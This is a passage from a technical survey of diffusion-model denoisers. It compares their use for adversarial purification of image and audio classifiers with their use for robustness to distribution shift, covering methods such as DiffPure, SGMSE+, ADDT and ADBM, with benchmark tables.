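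### Stricter tests of audio purifiers

Nobody seems to have published a fixed-randomness or worst-of-several test of an audio purifier. AudioPure's 84% robust accuracy was measured using gradients from the adjoint method, which overstated DiffPure's robustness on images. Wu and colleagues averaged gradients over up to 25 noise draws, which had little effect. However, averaging cannot correct inaccurate gradients. Computing exact gradients should be much easier for AudioPure than for DiffPure because AudioPure calls its denoiser only three times.

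### Removing noise of an unfamiliar kind

*Speech enhancement* removes background noise from a recording, and *dereverberation* removes room echoes. Most systems are predictive, meaning they learn from pairs of noisy and clean recordings to output a single estimate of the clean speech. The diffusion model SGMSE+ learns from similar pairs but is generative. It starts from the noisy spectrogram with Gaussian noise added, then runs a reverse chain in which the network takes the noisy recording as input at every step.

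Researchers measure generalisation by training a system on one collection of recordings and testing it on another. In *Speech Enhancement and Dereverberation with Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2022), SGMSE+ performed about as well as predictive systems when trained and tested on the same collection. When the collections differed, it beat every predictive system on every measure, and a listening test gave the same result.

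Part of that advantage may depend on which systems the diffusion models were compared with. *StoRM* (2022) tested a predictive system with the same type of network as the diffusion model and found that it generalised reasonably well to a new dataset. The StoRM method runs a predictive network and then a diffusion model, which corrected some of the predictive network's errors on unfamiliar data.

Changing the collection can also change the speakers, noise and rooms at once. *Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement in Matched and Mismatched Conditions Using a Heun-Based Sampler* (2023) uses a more thorough design, with five collections each of speech, noise and room echoes. It trains models on one or four collections of each kind, tests them on those left out, and averages the results over five such splits. *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (2026) reports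 that small test collections remain common and that many lack variety in the type and loudness of noise.

### How a prior for clean speech handles new noise

A diffusion model trained only on clean speech has no noise collection to overfit to. Bayes' rule allows a program to combine it with a separate description of the noise. In the form that Zhu, Wen and Duan (2025) give in *Audio Generation Through Score-Based Generative Modeling*, with the guidance strength set to 1, the score splits into two terms:

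∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

Here y is the noisy recording. The first term comes from the denoiser and favours plausible speech. The second favours speech that could have produced the recording, and only this term depends on the noise.

Suppose the noise at one frequency and moment is Gaussian with variance v. If x is a candidate value for the clean speech and y is the recorded value, the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to x is (y − x)/v, so the recording has more influence where the noise is weaker. If clean speech is also Gaussian, the best estimate shrinks the recorded value as in the earlier two-direction example, with v replacing the variance of the purifier's noise. The program can estimate v from the recording, for example by repeatedly estimating the speech, treating the remainder as noise and updating v. The values of v differ between a hum and a hiss,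 but the denoiser's weights stay the same.

*Diffusion-based Frameworks for Unsupervised Speech Enhancement* (2026) tested this approach with a system called DiffUSEEN. DiffUSEEN's scores fell less on a new dataset than those of systems trained on both speech and noise, including SGMSE+. But DiffUSEEN never trains on noise, so the noise is equally new to it in both datasets, and only the speech becomes less familiar. The smaller drop is therefore partly a result of the design and does not mean that the enhanced speech is better overall.

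The approach should work worst when the noise is itself speech, because a second person talking in the background is probable under a prior for clean speech, much as fog is probable under a prior for photographs.

### Invented and altered speech

When noise covers part of a word, the recording may no longer be enough to determine what the speaker said. The words "bat" and "pat" differ mainly in a brief sound at the start. If a door slams at that moment, v is large, the second term in the formula is close to zero, and the choice between the words depends mostly on the prior. A random reverse chain can then produce a clear "pat" with no sign that the word was uncertain.

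*StoRM* shows milder versions of this problem. When the noise was slightly louder than the speech, a diffusion enhancer added voice-like sounds at the beginning of a recording. In an echoing room, it partly destroyed the *formants*, the bands of strong frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another. The predictive network also distorted the speech in both examples, severely in the echoing room, but an invented voice is harder to recognise as an error than a muffled one.

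Scores for sound quality can miss errors in the words. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, attacked recordings processed by an audio codec had a higher predicted listener rating for naturalness than those processed by the one-step version of the learned-noise defence (2.0 against 1.3), but also a higher word error rate (10.1% against 6.2%). The codec is not a diffusion model, but the result shows why enhancement studies should measure word accuracy as well as sound quality.

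### One audio model for both problems

None of these audio studies tests the same diffusion model for both robustness to attacks and accuracy on shifted data. Makarov and colleagues come closest by attacking SGMSE+, a model built to remove background noise. They add a perturbation to a noisy recording so that the enhanced version contains a different sentence. They compare SGMSE+ with two predictive systems that use the same type of network on 100 pairs of recordings, and compute gradients through all 25 of SGMSE+'s reverse steps.

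A lower word error rate against the attacker's sentence means a more successful attack. Under the same limits on audibility and size, the rate was 20% and 23% for the predictive systems and 80% for the diffusion model, SGMSE+, even though its perturbations were louder. SGMSE+ was therefore much harder to control. The scores do not measure whether a listener would still have understood the original sentence.

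Makarov and colleagues attribute this resistance to random sampling. They also describe attacks that keep the noise fixed, which is the closest audio equivalent to testing a purifier with fixed randomness. If randomness is the main cause, the image results suggest that much of the resistance would disappear once the attacker knew the noise.

The experiment does not settle the question of a shared component. SGMSE+ was itself the target of the attack rather than a defence for another system, and its training and test recordings came from the same collection. Removing adversarial perturbations and removing background noise also need very different noise levels. Attacks on speaker verification usually keep the signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, whereas in Makarov and colleagues' recordings it ranged from 17.5 decibels down to −2.5, where the background noise has more energy than the speech.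 AudioPure had already lost much of its accuracy at ten steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.07, so using it against loud background noise would probably require some guidance to preserve the words.

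## Whether the same denoiser can serve both purposes

The same diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, gave some protection against adversarial attacks in DiffPure and raised accuracy on severely corrupted images in DDA. But DiffPure lowered accuracy on those images, and DDA's results do not cover attacks designed to defeat it. DiffAug used one diffusion model in its tests of both distribution shift and certified robustness to attacks, but each classifier needed further training.

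DDA would probably be weak against adaptive attacks. Its guidance compares averages over blocks of pixels. If an attacker shifts all 16 pixels of a 4 × 4 block in the same direction, averaging doesn't reduce the change, and the guidance pulls the output back towards the attacked image.

Averaging in the classifier's prediction for the untouched image protects DDA from its own mistakes on shifted data but creates another weakness. If an attack makes the classifier assign 99% probability to a wrong class on the untouched image, the right label can win only if it leads that class by at least 98 percentage points on the denoised image. The one-step ensemble is less exposed because the untouched image supplies only one of its ten predictions, so an average lead of 11 points on the nine denoised images would be enough.

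### Attacking shifted images

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both problems at once by attacking 706 classifiers built to resist adversarial perturbations, starting from shifted images. For CIFAR-10, the shifts were the 15 standard corruptions, each at five severities, and four alternative test sets, one of them made of renditions. The table shows accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, with and without an attack of up to 8/255.

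| Adversarially trained classifier | Ordinary | Shifted | Attacked | Shifted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 50 million generated images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 70.6% | 66.2% | 42.7% |
| Same network design, extra real photographs | 91.1% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 42.5% |
| TRADES, an older training method | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |

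Generated images and extra photographs gave almost the same robustness on shifted data. The best classifier in the table keeps 63% of its robust accuracy under shift and TRADES keeps 60%, so better robustness on ordinary images carried over in about the same proportion as before. Li, Wang and colleagues instead conclude that progress on ordinary images brings diminishing returns under shift, because the most robust classifiers lose the most percentage points.

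Averaged over the CIFAR-10 classifiers, robust accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points on noisy images, 30 on foggy ones, 32 on low-contrast ones and 38 on renditions. Denoisers also handle noise well and fog badly. The classifiers probably lost more accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images because these shifts shrink the differences within an image, while the attacker can still change it by the same amount.

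The benchmark follows RobustBench's entry rules, which exclude defences that use randomness at test time. It therefore measures the effect of training on images generated by diffusion models but doesn't test purifiers. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also considers attacks and shifts together, but for fine-tuned models, not denoisers.

### When adversarial training makes a shift worse

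Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on shortcuts such as the background. They also proved a result for linear models that explains why.

Suppose a model predicts w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2, where x_1 describes the object and x_2 the background, and the two are always equal in the training data. Any weights that add up to 1 predict equally well on that data. An ℓ2 attack of length r can change the prediction by up to r·√(w_1² + w_2²). This is r if the model uses only the object, but about 0.71r if it splits the weight equally, so adversarial training favours the equal split. A model with that split predicts wrongly when the background stops matching the object.

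Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attack can change the prediction by at most r·(|w_1| + |w_2|). This equals r whether or not the model uses the background, so there is no reason to use it unless the background feature varies more. If x_2 is three times as large as x_1, a weight of one third on x_2 alone is enough, and the attack can change the prediction by only r/3.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on ordinary photographs, but accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, fell more than proportionally. In a test that swapped backgrounds between classes, nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks and five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks. The relative loss was 18.9% for one ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 and 9.7% for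 an ordinary one.

Later results in *OODRobustBench* fit this pattern for corruptions, where performance on ordinary images predicts performance on corrupted ones well. The paper also reports a few adversarial training methods that may do better under shift than this relationship predicts, so the trade-off may not be fixed.

Purification avoids this mechanism because it doesn't change the classifier's weights. The diffusion classifiers' success on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, also suggests that a generative model need not have the same problem. But neither point shows how a purifier affects a classifier's use of backgrounds.

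### How much noise each problem needs

A purifier used against both adversarial attacks and corruptions needs a different noise level for each. DiffPure uses a t of about 100 to 150 against attacks on photographs of everyday objects, while corruptions may need a t of 500 or more, and unaltered photographs need no noise.

Stronger attacks make the conflict between robust and clean accuracy clearer. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose with the noise level and then fell. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used exact gradients with 200 attack steps and found that robust accuracy kept rising over the range tested, while clean accuracy kept falling. Noise is still useful only up to a point. In *LoRID* (2024), purified images keep their content at t = 200 but inevitably differ from the originals at t = 500, because too much of the original information is lost.

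Noise serves a different purpose for blurred images, which is to let the denoiser supply missing detail. Suppose the fine detail in sharp photographs is Gaussian with variance λ, and blur has erased it completely. If the purifier adds noise of variance λ/10, an ideal random reverse chain produces detail with only 17% of the normal variance. With noise of variance λ, the figure is 75%. But adding that much noise to a sharp photograph halves the strength of its real detail, and the denoiser adds invented detail to make up the difference. In the blurred photograph, the new detail is typical of sharp photographs but doesn't recover what the blur erased.

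Sketches need still more noise. For a rough estimate, suppose each number in a CIFAR-sized sketch differs by 1 from the matching photograph on the −1 to 1 scale, as white paper differs from mid-grey. At t = 500, the closeness factor from the earlier formula multiplies the photograph's probability by about e^−131, compared with e^−12 for the brightened image. The factor for the sketch doesn't reach e^−12 until about t = 690, where the weight on the input is only 0.09 and the denoiser has little information left about what the sketch shows.

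### Choosing the noise level for each image

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) addresses part of this conflict by estimating how far each input lies from clean data and adding less noise to cleaner-looking images. It gives an example in which t = 100 is too low to remove the attack. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) similarly argues that, within a single image, adding equal noise to every region makes it hard to remove an attack while keeping the content.

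Distance from clean data is an unreliable guide to how much noise a purifier should add when the inputs include natural shifts. A diffusion model's likelihood bound did not separate foggy CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, so a purifier that used it would add little noise to the foggy images. A sketch lies far from photographs, so it would get a lot of noise, which could erase its subject. Choosing the right amount would also require identifying why an image is unusual.

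An attacker could also exploit the choice by finding a perturbation that fools the classifier and makes the image look clean, so that the purifier adds too little noise. The selective purifier for fake speech similarly missed most of the attacks designed to avoid its stronger purification. However, Dou and colleagues found that fooling the classifier conflicted with keeping their purifier's reconstruction error low, so the weakness may depend on the measure used to choose the noise level.

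A designer could set a minimum noise level suited to attacks. An attacker could then no longer avoid purification, but could still try to raise the noise until it destroys the content. Ordinary photographs would also lose some detail. Dual randomised smoothing is more rigorous because its certificate covers the choice of noise level as well as the label, but it requires many noisy copies of each input.

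### Denoisers trained against attacks

Training the denoiser on attacked images can improve purification without raising the noise level. Liu and colleagues call their version Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT). For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It noises the image, calls the denoiser once and passes the result to a frozen classifier. It then adjusts a perturbation over five rounds to increase the classifier's error.
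2. It replaces the perturbation's values with draws from a normal distribution, keeping their order from smallest to largest. This preserves much of the perturbation's pattern while making its values look like ordinary noise.
3. It mixes the result with fresh Gaussian noise and trains the denoiser to recover the clean image.

With their settings, the adversarial part makes up about 0.8% of the noise variance at t = 100, and never more than 9%.

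On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under 200 attack steps with 20 noise draws each, while clean accuracy stayed at about 89%. Robust accuracy also rose in the fixed-randomness test, so the denoiser removed more of the attack instead of just making it harder to optimise. Extra training on clean images gave no improvement, which rules out longer training as the cause. But on ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%, or about five images out of 1,024.

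ADBM, short for Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model, changes the path that the denoiser learns. DiffPure assumes that noise makes attacked and clean images similar enough for an ordinary reverse chain to work. Li, Sun and colleagues instead train a chain that starts from the noised attacked image and ends at the clean one. If purification starts at level T, the part of the perturbation δ that remains at level t is

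ᾱ_T(1 − ᾱ_t) / (√ᾱ_t(1 − ᾱ_T)) · δ

On DDPM's schedule with T = 100, the share of the perturbation δ is 95% at the start, 26% at t = 50 and zero at the end. The network learns to predict the Gaussian noise plus a matching share of δ. The training attacks target a frozen classifier, and fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. ADBM and the adversarially trained classifier were both trained against ℓ∞ attacks only.

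| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

ADBM averaged 4.4 points higher than DiffPure, and the gain extended to attacks it had not trained on. The standard deviations are about 2 points, so the improvement under ℓ2 is uncertain. Training on attacks generated without the classifier raised the average by only 1 point, which suggests that the denoiser needs to learn which changes matter for classification.

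Li, Sun and colleagues also prove that ADBM would remove attacks perfectly if its training loss reached zero. But the loss can't reach zero on real images, because even the best denoiser returns an average of the possible originals.

*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to purifiers that are not diffusion models. The method adds noise to an image, hides parts of it and uses a generative network to fill in the gaps. It then fine-tunes that network to help a frozen classifier label attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85% with one network and from 44.73% to 59.18% with another. AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of random defences, so these figures may be too high. In a test that averaged gradients over noise draws, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm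 of 1, the better network gained less, rising from 63.09% to 68.75%.

Lin and colleagues aim to advance "both robustness and generalization", in the words of the paper's full title, and by generalisation they mean resistance to unseen attacks. On such attacks AToP did slightly better than DiffPure, for example 56.4% against 55.0% on StAdv. The tests do not include fog, sketches or other natural shifts. The team first tried to fine-tune a diffusion model, but generating 1,000 images and training on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the network they chose.

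### Is an attack-trained denoiser still a general prior?

A denoiser trained against one classifier can protect others. The denoiser that Liu and colleagues trained against a WideResNet-28-10 raised the robust accuracy of the larger WideResNet-70-16 from 48.93% to 52.54%. Li, Sun and colleagues found that an ADBM denoiser worked about as well with two new classifiers as denoisers trained for those classifiers did. An engineer could therefore reuse such a denoiser, at least for classifiers with the same classes.

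It is less clear how well the denoiser still models images in general after ADDT. Liu and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance between generated and real CIFAR-10 images, where lower is better. The distance was 3.2 for the original model, 3.5 after more training on clean images, 5.2 after ADDT, and 13.6 after ADDT without the step that makes perturbations look Gaussian. Liu and colleagues call the quality after ADDT comparable to the original, but the increase suggests that the model has lost some accuracy as a prior.

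ADBM departs further from the original objective because its network also predicts part of an attack. Tweedie's formula therefore no longer turns the network's output into the exact slope of the log probability, which other methods need for tasks such as restoring speech. Training ADBM also requires attacks and labels, which an ordinary denoiser doesn't need.

The main experiments in ADDT and ADBM measure robustness to attacks, not accuracy on shifted data, so we don't know how this training affects accuracy on foggy images or renditions. An engineer could keep the original weights for shifted data and use the fine-tuned ones against attacks. Using two sets of weights would support the recipe claim or the objective claim, but not the weights claim, which requires one network for both purposes.

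### Making the diffusion model itself robust

Other researchers train diffusion models to withstand errors in their inputs, without a classifier. In *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual goal of adversarial training for classifiers, keeping the output the same when a small perturbation δ is added to the input, is wrong for a denoiser. If the predicted noise stayed the same when x_t became x_t + δ, the estimated image x̂_0 would shift by δ/√ᾱ_t. To keep x̂_0 unchanged, the predicted noise has to change by δ/√(1 − ᾱ_t).

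Briglia and colleagues call this property equivariance and train for it with random or adversarial perturbations. In small three-dimensional tests, their model handled noisy training data and outliers better than an ordinary DDPM. Training the model to keep its output unchanged instead made the reverse process diverge. They also report strong performance on image data sets under heavy corruption and attack. However, the smoother model produced less varied samples. Losing rare examples may help if they are errors, but it could harm a prior for shifted data if they are genuine images.

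*Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a mismatch between how a denoiser is trained and how it is used. During training, the denoiser receives real images with noise added. During generation, it receives the output of its own previous step, so small errors can build up. The paper shows that training on perturbed noisy images reduces this problem, using a method that adds no extra computation. The method is meant to improve image generation. A purifier also denoises in repeated steps and might benefit too, but better images do not guarantee that a classifier will label them correctly under attack.

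In *CausalDiff*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) redesign the diffusion model for a labelled task. The model learns to separate features that determine the class, such as the shape of a horse's head, from those that don't, such as the horse's colour, and classifies using only the first kind. They report 86.39% average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over several unseen attacks, but some of these do not use the model's gradients, so the figure is not comparable with accuracy under a single strong attack. Ignoring colour and style should also help with images from a shifted distribution, but Zhang and colleagues distinguish their goal from out-of-distribution robustness and model only data like the training set.

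### Training, cost and evidence for each use

Purification may need fewer denoiser calls than the 100 or more that DiffPure usually makes. Li, Sun and colleagues found that one deterministic step kept 41.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% for 100 random steps. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the single step. ADBM averaged 52.8% over the three kinds of attack with one step, almost the same as with five.

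The table compares the main ways of using a denoiser with images. "Retraining" means training beyond the original diffusion model and classifier.

| Use | Retraining | Cost at test time | Tested against attacks | Tested on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification (DiffPure) | None | Usually 100 to 150 denoiser calls | Yes | Yes, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C |
| Purification with an attack-trained denoiser (ADDT, ADBM) | Denoiser | 1 to 100 calls | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
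| Certified prediction | None, though fine-tuning the classifier helps | One call for each of 10,000 or more noisy copies | Yes, with guarantees for small ℓ2 changes | No |
| Correcting shifted images (DDA) | None | About 5 seconds per image | No | Yes |
| Updating the classifier (Diffusion-TTA) | Classifier and sometimes denoiser, during use | About 55 seconds per image | No | Yes |
| Training on denoised images (DiffAug) | Classifier | No denoiser calls | Only through certificates | Yes |
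| Adversarial training on generated images | Classifier | No denoiser calls | Yes | Yes, including attacks on shifted images |
| Classifying from frozen features | Small classification head | One call | Yes, mostly with weak attacks | No |
| Diffusion classifier | Class-conditional diffusion model | Many calls, usually for each label | Yes | Yes, but with separately trained models |
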